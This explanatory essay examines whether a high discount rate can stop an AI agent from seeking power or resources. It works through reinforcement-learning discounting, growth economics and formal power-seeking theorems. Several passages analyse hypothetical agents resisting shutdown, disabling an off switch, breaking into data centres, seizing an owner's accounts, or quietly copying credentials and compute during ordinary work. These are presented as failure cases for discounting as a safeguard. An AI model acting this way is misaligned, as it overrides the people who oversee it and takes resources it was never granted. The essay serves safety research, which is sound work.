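# Can a high discount rate keep an AI agent from accumulating resources, and what does it cost?

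## What is a discount rate, and why might a high one make an agent safer?

A discount rate measures how fast a reward loses weight in a decision as it moves further into the future. Economists use discount rates to describe how people and firms trade money today against money later. AI researchers build a similar quantity into software agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions to pursue a goal. Some writers on AI risk have proposed using it as a safety measure. An agent that gives next year almost no weight has little to gain from resource accumulation, which means gathering money, computing power, influence or options for later use.

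### The discounted sum

The proposal comes out of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The field's standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, a numerical reward at every step, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of this sum:

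Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor, γ. An agent with γ near zero is short-sighted, while one with γ near one weighs distant rewards almost as heavily as close ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below one also keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, and guarantees that the usual methods for computing a best policy converge.

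If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted rewards sum to 1/(1−γ). An agent without discounting would collect the same total in 1/(1−γ) steps. This number of steps is the effective horizon, the span over which rewards still matter much to the agent.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Delay that halves a reward's weight (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
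|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

The effective horizon is a fairly loose rule of thumb. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still hold 37% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. This is log ε / log γ, rounded up, so covering all but 1% at γ = 0.99 takes 459 steps. An argument that an agent has no stake in events past a certain date should use the stricter number.

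With exponential discounting, the relative weight of two rewards depends only on the time between them, so an agent that prefers the larger, later reward today will still prefer it when both are close. People and animals tend to discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones, and they often reverse their choices as the earlier reward approaches. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that, among discount functions based solely on how far away a reward is, only the exponential avoids these reversals.

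### Factor, rate and length of step

The discount factor attaches to a step. The discount rate ρ (rho) attaches to a unit of time, and the two are linked by

γ = e^(−ρΔt),

where Δt is the length of a step. A high discount rate therefore means a low discount factor.

Much of the literature uses "discount rate" differently, which can reverse the meaning of a claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique, calls γ itself the "discount rate", as does much writing on reinforcement learning. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI safety, uses "a time discount rate of zero" to describe agents that care only about the present. An economist would take the same phrase to describe agents that value the future as much as the present. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, follow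 the economic usage, in which the discount rate is the proportional speed at which the weight on the future falls.

From here on, "discount factor" means γ and "discount rate" means ρ. The more impatient an agent is, the higher its discount rate. A myopic agent is the limiting case, in which γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts, or only the current episode's reward if the task is divided into episodes.

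The discount factor γ sets an agent's effective horizon in steps, so the horizon in physical time depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is 100 seconds if a step lasts a second and 100 days if it lasts a day. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) separates algorithmic time, counted in steps, from physical time. It points out that if an engineer shortens the step without changing γ, the agent becomes increasingly short-sighted in physical time. For example, a controller that acts 10 times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 10 seconds. At 50 actions a second, the same γ gives a horizon of only 2 seconds, and γ has to rise to about 0.998 to restore the original 10.

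Some engineers choose the physical horizon first and then set γ to match. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) describes a controller for an engine in which combustion waves circle a ring-shaped chamber. The controller acts every 10 time units, and the researchers wanted a horizon of 100 units, so they set γ to 0.9. A safety argument should also start from the physical horizon, because the same γ covers more time when an agent acts less often. Slowing an agent's decisions from one a second to one an hour, with γ unchanged, makes its horizon 3,600 times longer.

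### From instrumental convergence to impatience

A high discount rate is supposed to reduce the danger described by the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published conference talk on the paper, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has reason to resist being switched off, because once off it would play no more games. It also has reason to take more space, matter and energy, because they would help with chess as with almost any other goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named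 the thesis and stated it more carefully as the claim that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the thesis establishes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of it but mostly leaves open how much more likely a randomly chosen agent is to prefer more power to less. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that formal work gives little argument for moving from claims about avoiding shutdown to claims about accumulating resources.

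Both founding arguments depend on a long future. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", and Omohundro's case for self-improvement is that a better algorithm brings better performance forever. Discounting reduces the weight of rewards in that future. If accumulating resources brings rewards only later, an agent that gives later rewards very little weight should not bother with it. If the discount rate halves a reward's weight every day, a reward half a year away has about 10⁻⁵⁵ of the weight of an immediate one.

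Bostrom himself lists "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment" in a footnote as one possible reason a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped. But in the next footnote he says that discounting alone need not stop an expansion, because it shrinks the future downsides of expanding along with the future gains.

People have discussed the idea on LessWrong for years, usually in passing. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* mentions that many proposed agent designs use discounting to ensure short time horizons, with rates that can reach 90% per second or more. At 90% per second, a reward loses half its weight in about 0.3 seconds.

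*Rationalists don't care about the future*, another post there, models a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light, so that the number of stars within its reach grows roughly with the square of time. The post halves the weight of future utility every ten years. This exponential decline eventually outweighs the growth, but the first ten years hold only about 3% of the discounted value, and half of it arrives after year 39. The post mistakenly swaps the two parts of the integral and concludes that everything after the first ten years makes up only 3.3% of the total. Its conclusion that later years count for little does hold in its other case, where subjective time runs a hundred times faster and the weight halves about every five weeks. In that case, the years after the tenth hold about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total.

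The corrected figures show that a discount rate based on ordinary investment returns, like the post's, would leave galactic expansion well worth pursuing, so a rate meant as a safety measure would have to be far steeper. The post was a complaint about discounting, since its author feared that a rational maximiser would neglect the far future. Safety researchers are interested in its concession that an AI indifferent to the future might fail to expand into space but would not kill most of humanity as a precaution either.

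The same reasoning extends from resources to deception. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. Leaving the button alone resembles deceiving one's overseers, in that the agent gives up reward now to get more later. An agent that multiplies the next episode's reward by anything less than 0.1 should press it. (The post goes on to list ways in which even a fully myopic agent might refrain, for instance if it is unsure which time step it occupies.)

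### Limited foresight, deadlines and danger

Other things can make an agent pass up a long-term investment, and they don't offer the same protection.

Poor foresight is the easiest to confuse with impatience. A chess program that searches four moves ahead ignores a win on the fifth, although the win would count in full if the program found it. Gabaix and Laibson worked out how closely this can mimic discounting. Their agents are perfectly patient but can only estimate future rewards by noisy mental simulation, and the noise grows with the delay. A sensible agent trusts a noisy estimate less and leans more on its prior expectation, the average for rewards of that type. If that average is zero, the agent's estimate of a reward at delay t comes out, on average, as the true value multiplied by

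D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

provided the variance of the noise rises in proportion to the delay. Here α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. With α = 0.1, a reward ten periods away counts for half its true value. An observer who saw only the choices would take this for a hyperbolic discount function, though the agent has no preference for early rewards at all.

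Real impatience and apparent discounting respond differently to better information. Gabaix and Laibson argue that apparent discounting shrinks as agents become more intelligent, more experienced or more willing to think a choice through, and that it vanishes when they know the future fully. They cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing. An AI system that leaves resources alone because it can't predict what they would bring will therefore lose its restraint as its predictions improve, which is when the restraint matters most. Real impatience does not shrink as an agent becomes more intelligent, provided its preferences stay fixed.

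A fixed deadline also limits how far ahead an agent plans, but it is a separate design that weights rewards differently and has its own costs. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a LessWrong post, proposes "time preferences" for an AI system that only answers questions, meaning a date after which the system's utility drops to zero and stays there. With a deadline at step 100, a reward at step 99 counts in full and a reward at step 101 counts for nothing. With γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, the same rewards have weights of 0.37 and 0.36. The deadline also gets closer as the agent works, while the discounting agent's horizon always stays 100 steps ahead.

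An agent that may be switched off before it receives its reward is the hardest to distinguish from one that discounts. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but at each step has a probability p of being switched off, after which it receives nothing. Its chance of still running k steps later is (1−p)ᵏ, so its expected reward is the same sum as before with γ = 1−p. An agent with a 1% chance of shutdown per step therefore makes the same choices as one with γ = 0.99. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* generalises this equivalence by matching a discount function to a belief about the hazard, which is the risk the agent faces at each step.

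The equivalence holds only while the hazard is outside the agent's control. Unlike the agent's own preferences, a hazard is an obstacle to the agent, so an agent that can reduce it may have good reason to. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Multiplying γ by the 0.99 chance of survival gives about 0.989, for an effective horizon of 91 steps, so the agent behaves as if it were quite impatient. If it disables the off switch, its horizon rises to 1,000 steps.

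## When does gathering resources pay even for an impatient agent?

An agent can be truly impatient and still gain from accumulating resources, if the resources grow fast enough. Suppose it can spend a stock of resources today or let the stock grow and spend it later. Suppose also that its reward is proportional to what it spends. If the stock grows at a continuously compounded rate g, waiting for a time T multiplies it by e^(gT), while the weight of the reward shrinks by a factor of e^(−ρT). Compared with spending at once, waiting is worth

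e^(gT) × e^(−ρT) = e^((g−ρ)T).

This is greater than 1 exactly when g exceeds ρ, so accumulation is worthwhile when the stock doubles in less time than a reward takes to lose half its weight. For an agent that acts in steps, growth per step must exceed 1/γ − 1, which is 1% at γ = 0.99, 11% at γ = 0.9 and 100% at γ = 0.5.

Take a discount rate of 1 per year, which halves a reward's weight about every eight months. If resources double every year, g is 0.69. A year's wait is then worth 0.74 times as much as spending today, and a ten-year wait only 0.05 times as much, so the agent spends at once. If resources double every month, g is 8.3, and a year's wait is worth about 1,500 times as much as spending today. The same agent now has every reason to hoard. In fact it never spends anything, because another month of waiting always looks better. (These cases, and the later ones with ρ = 1 per year,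 are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.)

### How fast could resources grow?

Whether ρ = 1 per year is high enough depends on the returns available to the agent. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives a doubling time of roughly 30 years for countries' output in recent history. Almost any discount rate proposed for safety would be high enough if the agent's resources grew that slowly.

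An automated economy could grow much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US data on what 398 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work and technology otherwise stood still. After allowing for construction delays and costlier raw materials, it finds a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year with round-the-clock staffing and 0.95 if no machine ever stops. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* considers the narrower case of a wartime-like surge in demand and estimates doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. The economist Robin Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that an economy of "ems", or human minds copied onto computers, might grow far faster still, doubling roughly every month.

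| Growth process | Doubling time | g per year | Value of waiting a year at ρ = 1 (spending now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output, recent history | 30 years | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Automated economy, round-the-clock staffing | 1.2 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Automated economy, machines never stop | 9 months | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Four-legged robots, demand surge | 5–8 months | 1.0–1.7 | 1.0–1.9 |
| Economy of ems | 1 month | 8.3 | 1,500 |

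A discount rate of 1 per year is only just above the growth rate of the automated economy. But an agent deciding whether to invest would compare its discount rate with its own return, which can at first be much higher than the growth rate of a whole economy or industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a humanoid robot costing $30,000 to build would produce about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, paying for itself in about six weeks. Before running costs, that is a return of about 8.7 per year, close to the rate for monthly doubling in the table. The return would fall as robots became common and wages dropped, but an agent that invested early would find accumulation worthwhile even with a discount rate well above the economy's growth rate.

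### Diminishing returns and the Keynes–Ramsey rule

So far we have assumed that doubling the resources doubles the reward. For many goals, though, each extra unit of resources adds less reward than the last, which gives the agent a reason to spread its use of resources over time. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out the best plan for a nation in this position. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments, but he included a discount rate in part of his analysis.

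The derivation compares spending one unit now with spending it a moment dt later. Waiting turns the unit into 1 + g dt units, and discounting multiplies the reward from each by 1 − ρ dt. On the best plan the agent can't gain by shifting spending either way, so the reward from one more unit of spending must fall over time at the rate g − ρ. Economists usually assume that this marginal reward equals c^(−η), where c is spending per unit of time. That gives the Keynes–Ramsey rule:

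(1/c)(dc/dt) = (g − ρ)/η.

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of spending. On the right, g is the return on resources, ρ is the discount rate, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending rises. Doubling the agent's spending halves the value of the next unit if η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in an essay on AI and interest rates, write the rule as r = ρ + σg, where r is the return, σ plays the role of η, and g is the growth of consumption, not the return.

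Diminishing returns of this kind change the speed of accumulation but not its threshold, because η is positive and the sign of the growth rate depends only on g − ρ. If the return is constant and the agent has no other income, its resources grow at the same rate as its spending. With ρ = 1 per year, η = 1 and resources that would double every year if left alone, the stock shrinks by 26% a year. If the resources would instead double every month, the agent reinvests 88% of its return and the stock doubles every 35 days. With η raised to 2, it still doubles every 69 days.

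*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the rule to an automated economy in which people consume part of the output. That consumption lowers growth with round-the-clock staffing from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, which fits a planner's discount rate of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. If the discount rate were 1, the rule would give growth of −0.27 a year, and the economy would consume its own capital.

An impatient agent should therefore run its resources down whenever its return is below its discount rate. Ramsey ended his paper by conjecturing that, if people differ in patience, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved a version of this for households that earn wages and can save but not borrow. In their model, the most patient household's saving eventually pushes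 the return on capital, after depreciation, down to that household's discount rate. Everyone else then earns less than their discount rate and has no reason to hold capital. After some finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages.

A safety designer would hope for this result, though it also means that the resources an impatient AI gives up go to someone more patient, who may be a person or another AI. But Mitra and Sorger's proof needs continuous time, and they cite counterexamples in discrete time, where some impatient households' capital does not tend toward zero. Bouché and Pakhnin show in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient agents can also keep some capital when new agents continually enter with none.

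Production can also have diminishing returns, so that g falls as the stock grows. The agent then keeps accumulating only until its return drops to its discount rate, so impatience limits its final stock. If output rises with the cube root of capital and nothing wears out, a discount rate ten times higher leads to a final stock about 32 times smaller. But in standard models, returns fall because the supply of labour doesn't keep up with the supply of machines. If machines can also supply the labour, this limit weakens, and may disappear until land, energy or materials run short. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to replicate themselves would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

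Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) made an early comparison of discount rates with explosive growth. It used a form of the Keynes–Ramsey rule with a discount rate of about 3% a year, which Hanson thought evolution would favour because a child shares only half a parent's genes. He argued that human impatience limits the return on capital at low growth rates, while the world's wealth is the limit at high ones, because people already save about as much as they can. He was asking how fast an economy of human investors could grow, and did not propose making AI agents impatient.

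### A single large gain

Taking over a company's servers, or acquiring a patent, is a one-off gain more than a process of compound growth. Suppose an agent now receives a reward of 1 per step. It can give up all reward for d steps and then receive k per step forever. If it declines, its discounted rewards sum to 1/(1−γ). If it accepts, they sum to γᵈk/(1−γ). Accepting pays when

k > γ^(−d).

| Discount factor γ | d = 1 step | d = 10 steps | d = 100 steps |
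|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

*The payoff multiple k that makes the investment worthwhile.*

At γ = 0.5, a one-step wait is worthwhile if it more than doubles the agent's reward, while a ten-step wait must increase the reward more than a thousandfold. This is the same comparison of g with ρ, since multiplying the reward by k over d steps gives an average growth rate of (ln k)/d per step.

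The multiple k applies to reward, so even a large gain in resources may not be enough. If reward rises with the square root of resources, the agent has to quadruple its resources to double its reward, and it needs about a million times as many to multiply its reward by 1,024. Risk also raises the required k. If the attempt succeeds with probability q and failure leaves the agent with nothing, k has to exceed γ^(−d)/q. With γ = 0.5, a one-step seizure that works one time in ten must multiply the reward by more than 20.

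Other changes to the example make accumulation easier. I have assumed that the agent gives up its whole reward while it invests, but a software agent may be able to carry on with its task and gather resources on the side. If it gives up only a fraction s of its reward, the condition becomes

k > 1 + s(γ^(−d) − 1).

At γ = 0.5 and d = 10, an agent that gives up 1% of its reward needs k to be above 11 instead of 1,024. If it gives up 0.1%, k need only be a little above 2. If it gives up nothing, any k above 1 makes the investment worthwhile. Impatience raises the k required only when the agent must sacrifice reward up front. This is a serious gap if an agent can acquire spare computing power or copy credentials during its ordinary work.

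*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a long enough time horizon as one of several conditions for an AI to want to take over the world. For example, an AI that only has to fetch coffee within five minutes gets no help from a takeover that takes longer than that. According to the essay, many takeover plans probably require a fair amount of patience, but the horizon an AI needs depends on how fast it can seize power and use it. A discounting agent has no such cut-off, so as long as γ is above zero, a large enough payoff can make up for any delay.

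### Quick seizures and slow projects

Discounting is therefore much better at preventing slow accumulation than quick seizures. Suppose again that ρ is 1 per year, and that an agent could forgo its reward for five years to build a business that would then bring in ten times as much reward. It would decline, because a five-year delay is worthwhile only if later rewards are more than 148 times as large. The same agent would give up a day's reward to break into a data centre if that raised its later rewards by more than 0.3%.

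A designer could raise ρ until the agent no longer gained from the break-in. If the break-in would double the agent's reward after a day, ρ has to be above 253 per year, which means rewards lose more than half their weight every day. A reward a week away then has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so the agent has little reason to start any task that takes a week to produce a reward.

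A seizure can also be worthwhile when its gains are temporary and the agent gets no reward afterwards. Suppose that at γ = 0.5 the agent gives up one step of reward, receives k for each of the next five steps, and then gets nothing. The seizure is worthwhile if k exceeds 2.06, compared with 2 for a gain that lasts forever.

The condition k > γ^(−d) doesn't depend on whether an investment is harmful. Imagine two projects that each take ten steps and then double the agent's reward. One is an honest improvement to a factory, and the other is a plan to take control of its owner's accounts. At γ = 0.9 the agent rejects both, because a ten-step delay requires a multiple of 2.9. If each took five steps, it would accept both, because the threshold would be 1.7. A discount rate therefore deters harmful and useful investments equally unless they differ in delay, payoff or up-front cost.

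Where they differ, I think the difference often favours the harmful kind, because building something usually takes longer than taking it. According to Epoch AI, building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. If an agent with ρ = 1 per year had to forgo its reward during construction, a one-year build would have to multiply that reward by 2.7 to be worthwhile, and a two-year build by 7.4. Taking control of an existing factory might take only days.

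Competition may make this worse. Hanson argued that when many investors can pursue the same opportunity, they race to be first, and each project starts as soon as it offers a competitive return. Lawful projects with quick, enormous payoffs should then be scarce, because someone will usually have started them already. Law-abiding competitors leave theft and fraud alone, so an agent that considers only quick, large gains may find that an unusual share of its remaining options are illegal. I infer this from Hanson's argument and know of no data that test it.

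### Accelerating growth and fast agents

Growth may speed up after full automation, so g may not be constant. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that growth would be faster than exponential, and Trammell and Korinek find that automating research as well as production would accelerate the change. If g varies, the value of a long wait depends on the average g over the whole period, so an agent can have reason to accumulate before g exceeds its discount rate.

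Suppose the discount rate ρ is 1 per year and resources grow at 0.1 per year today, with the growth rate rising by 0.2 every year. Growth passes the discount rate after four and a half years, and resources saved until after year nine are worth more, even after discounting, than resources spent today. An agent whose reward is proportional to its spending, and who foresees this, should hoard from the start. An agent with η = 1 spends at the same proportional rate whatever returns it expects later, so its stock falls to 13% of the original after four and a half years. The stock then grows, and after year nine it exceeds the original amount. Someone who watched this agent for four years would see its resources shrink and might wrongly conclude that its discount rate prevents it from accumulating resources.

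In some models, growth accelerates so sharply that output would become infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate is 1 divided by the time left until that date, it overtakes a discount rate of 1 per year in the final year and a discount rate of 365 per year on the final day. No fixed discount rate in such a model is high enough to deter the agent from accumulating resources, although real growth would run into physical limits first. By contrast, the galactic expansion described earlier grows with the square of time, so its growth rate is 2/t, which falls below 1 per year after two years.

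The agent's speed matters too, because a fixed γ makes a faster agent more impatient in calendar time. At γ = 0.99, an agent that acts once a day has a discount rate of 3.7 per year, which is too low to discourage it from pursuing resources that double monthly. An agent that acts once an hour has a rate of 88 per year, which is high enough. But a seizure that consists of ten quick digital actions takes ten steps at any speed, so the threshold stays at 1.1.

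A designer could instead keep ρ fixed in calendar time and adjust γ to the length of a step. A faster agent then needs a smaller gain to justify a takeover. With ρ = 1 per year, a takeover that needs 1,000 actions requires a multiple of about 15 if the agent acts once a day. If it acts once a second, the takeover takes 17 minutes and almost any gain is enough.

Whether an agent discounts by subjective or calendar time can matter a lot, as Hanson's ems show. He estimates that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so the month it takes the economy to double would feel like most of a century, and the economy would grow by only about 0.8% per subjective year. An em that discounted at Hanson's human rate of 3% per subjective year would therefore spend its savings, even in the fastest-growing economy in the table. If it instead discounted at 3% per calendar year, with η = 1,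 it would reinvest more than 99% of its return.

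## What do the theorems on power-seeking say about discounting?

The agents in the examples so far had known goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead proved what would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. Their theorems cover finite Markov decision processes in which each state carries a reward and the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning a rule of action that earns the highest possible discounted reward. Some of their theorems hold at every discount factor, but their result on shutdown holds only for an agent that does not discount at all.

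### How POWER is defined

An agent is in a strong position if it could do well whatever it turned out to want. Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a number. Let V\*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward an agent can expect to collect starting from state s, and let R(s) be the reward of s itself. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can't influence. The factor (1−γ)/γ makes the weights on all future steps add up to 1.

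Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can still stay but must return immediately after each visit to the other state, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 0.67 at γ near 0 to 0.58 at γ = 1. The forced return makes little difference to an impatient agent because it happens one step after the visit, and the agent heavily discounts rewards from that step on.

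The scaling factor matters for any argument about impatience. Rearranging the definition gives

average V\*(s, γ) = average R(s) + (γ/(1−γ)) × POWER(s, γ).

The multiplier γ/(1−γ) is 99 at γ = 0.99, 1 at γ = 0.5 and 0.11 at γ = 0.1. So an impatient agent would give up far less immediate reward than a patient one to be in the state with more POWER, even if the difference in POWER between the two states is the same for both agents.

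### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues define "most" goals using a reward function's orbit, which is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its values among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as contradict it, so a tie is enough. Turner and colleagues apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions. Every member of an orbit counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

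| Claim about most reward functions | Discount factors covered |
|---|---|
| States with more options have more POWER | Every γ |
| Actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal | Every γ |
| States that give access to more lasting outcomes have more POWER | γ = 1, and in many cases γ close to 1 |
| Optimal policies tend to end in larger sets of lasting outcomes, and so to avoid shutdown | γ = 1 |
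| Optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense | Conjecture for γ near 1 |

The first two results need a strict symmetry. After some relabelling of states, the futures open to the agent on one side of the comparison must include an exact, step-for-step copy of those on the other. Turner and colleagues concede that this is hard to satisfy. At γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, so only rewards in the states it keeps returning to matter. The symmetry then has to hold only for those lasting outcomes, so the theorems apply much more widely. Shutdown is a single lasting outcome, and most environments offer many others. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes, so for most reward functions an agent with γ = 1 avoids immediate death.

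A small example shows why that result needs patience. An agent can switch itself off immediately, or it can spend one step in a corridor and then settle for good in one of two rooms. The off state pays its reward at every step forever, as it does in the theorems. Staying on is better when

(1−γ) × corridor reward + γ × better room's reward > off-state reward.

The rewards 10, 9, 7 and 0 can go to the off state, the corridor and the two rooms in 24 ways. At γ = 0.99, staying on is optimal in 16 of them. At γ = 0.5 it is optimal in only 10, so most arrangements favour shutdown. At γ = 0.01 the split is even, because the agent compares little more than the corridor with the off state. (These counts fix the starting state's reward at 0. If that reward is permuted too, as the definition of an orbit requires, shutdown still wins at γ = 0.5, by 64 arrangements to 56.)

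Impatience helps less if the agent has several alternatives to shutdown. An agent with γ near 0 goes to whichever next state has the highest reward. If it has four moves besides shutdown, and the rewards of all five next states are drawn independently from the same distribution, it chooses shutdown only one time in five. In the other four cases, it avoids shutdown because another state happens to have a higher reward, not because it is protecting its future.

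The table's last row matters most for resource accumulation, but it is the only one without a proof. Turner and colleagues extrapolate it from their other results. Even if it is true, it concerns only γ near 1. The theorems therefore don't show whether impatient agents would accumulate less, which is the main claim for a high discount rate.

### Short-term POWER

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), counts an action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Which action ranks higher can depend on the discount factor γ. Turner suggests that more short-sighted agents "might tend" to gather short-term POWER, and very patient ones long-term POWER.

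The thesis proves that at γ = 0, the action that seeks the most POWER leads to the state with the most immediate successors. The proof assumes that nearby actions have deterministic outcomes and that every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state with m successors has a POWER of m/(m+1) at γ = 0, which is the average of the highest of m draws. Two successors give 0.67 and nine give 0.90, even if all nine lead to dead ends one step later. At γ = 1, no move can increase the agent's expected POWER. If the agent can stay where it is, staying seeks as much POWER as any other action, because it can still go anywhere later and loses nothing by waiting.

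An impatient agent does not necessarily seek power as strongly as a patient one, even over a shorter range, because the action that seeks POWER may not be the one it prefers. An agent with γ near 0 chooses its next state almost entirely for that state's own reward, and the options beyond it carry a weight of only γ/(1−γ). In one of Turner's examples, going right leads to more POWER at every γ above 0, but at γ = 0.12, with rewards that tend to be high, going up is optimal with a probability of about 0.91.

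Short-term POWER can still be dangerous if the options it opens are dangerous. For example, a state from which an agent could immediately use any of a hundred stolen passwords has many successors. Impatience weakens the agent's reason to seek out that state, but an impatient agent that happened to reach it could still exploit those options.

### Goals that fit the training data

Real training rewards only some behaviour, so it doesn't pick goals from an orbit at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore considered only goals that fit what an agent did in training. For example, an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the end, could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. Both goals explain its behaviour in training equally well, and they lead to different behaviour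 only when somebody moves the coin.

They then put the agent in a new situation, from which it can reach only states that it never visited in training. It can shut down or do something else. Their proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Take a goal that fits the training data and makes shutdown optimal.
2. Choose another state that the agent could reach and keep returning to, and swap its reward with the shutdown state's. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because training never visited either state.
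3. Count the agent's visits to that state, discounting later ones. If the total exceeds 1, the agent now does better by visiting the state than by shutting down.

If n states pass this test, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n+1) of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown.

The discount factor enters through n. If the agent first reaches a state at step d and then stays there, its discounted number of visits is

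γ^(d−1) + γ^d + γ^(d+1) + … = γ^(d−1)/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.5, this total is 2 for a state one step away and exactly 1 for a state two steps away. It has to exceed 1, so only states one step away count. The next table shows the test applied to two simple worlds. In the first, the agent walks down a one-way corridor and can stop for good at any point after the start. In the second, the agent is on an endless grid and can move in one of four directions or stay put at each step.

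| Discount factor γ | Furthest state that counts (steps) | Corridor: n and minimum share avoiding shutdown | Grid: n and minimum share avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 (50%) | 5 (83%) |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 (67%) | 13 (93%) |
| 0.9 | 22 | 22 (96%) | 1,013 (99.9%) |
| 0.99 | 459 | 459 (99.8%) | 422,281 (99.9998%) |

(The theorem assumes a finite number of states, so the grid has to be finite but large enough that the agent can't reach its edge within the steps shown.)

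Impatience lowers the guaranteed share, but on the grid the share stays at 83% however far γ falls below 0.5. A state one step away where the agent can stay always passes the test, because 1/(1−γ) is greater than 1 for any γ above 0. To reduce n to zero, a designer would have to change the environment so that it had no such state.

The share is also only a lower bound. If no state passes the test, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may still avoid shutdown. A lower n therefore weakens the proof that an agent will resist shutdown, without showing that the agent will accept it.

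### Does shutdown pay once or forever?

Krakovna and Kramar get a strong result at γ = 0.9, whereas Turner and colleagues need γ = 1 for theirs. The main reason is that Krakovna and Kramar's agent collects the shutdown state's reward once and then nothing, while the agent in Turner and colleagues' earlier model collects that reward at every step forever.

Suppose the agent could instead settle in a state first reached at step d, and ignore any rewards on the way. If both states have the same reward, the alternative is worth this many times as much as shutdown:

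- γ^(d−1)/(1−γ) if shutdown pays once
- γ^(d−1) if shutdown pays forever

At γ = 0.9 and d = 10, the first figure is 3.9 and the second is 0.39. When shutdown gives reward only once, the alternative is worth more if its many later rewards make up for the delay, so a moderately high γ is enough. When shutdown gives reward forever, so does the alternative, but its rewards start later, so it can match shutdown only if d = 1 or γ = 1.

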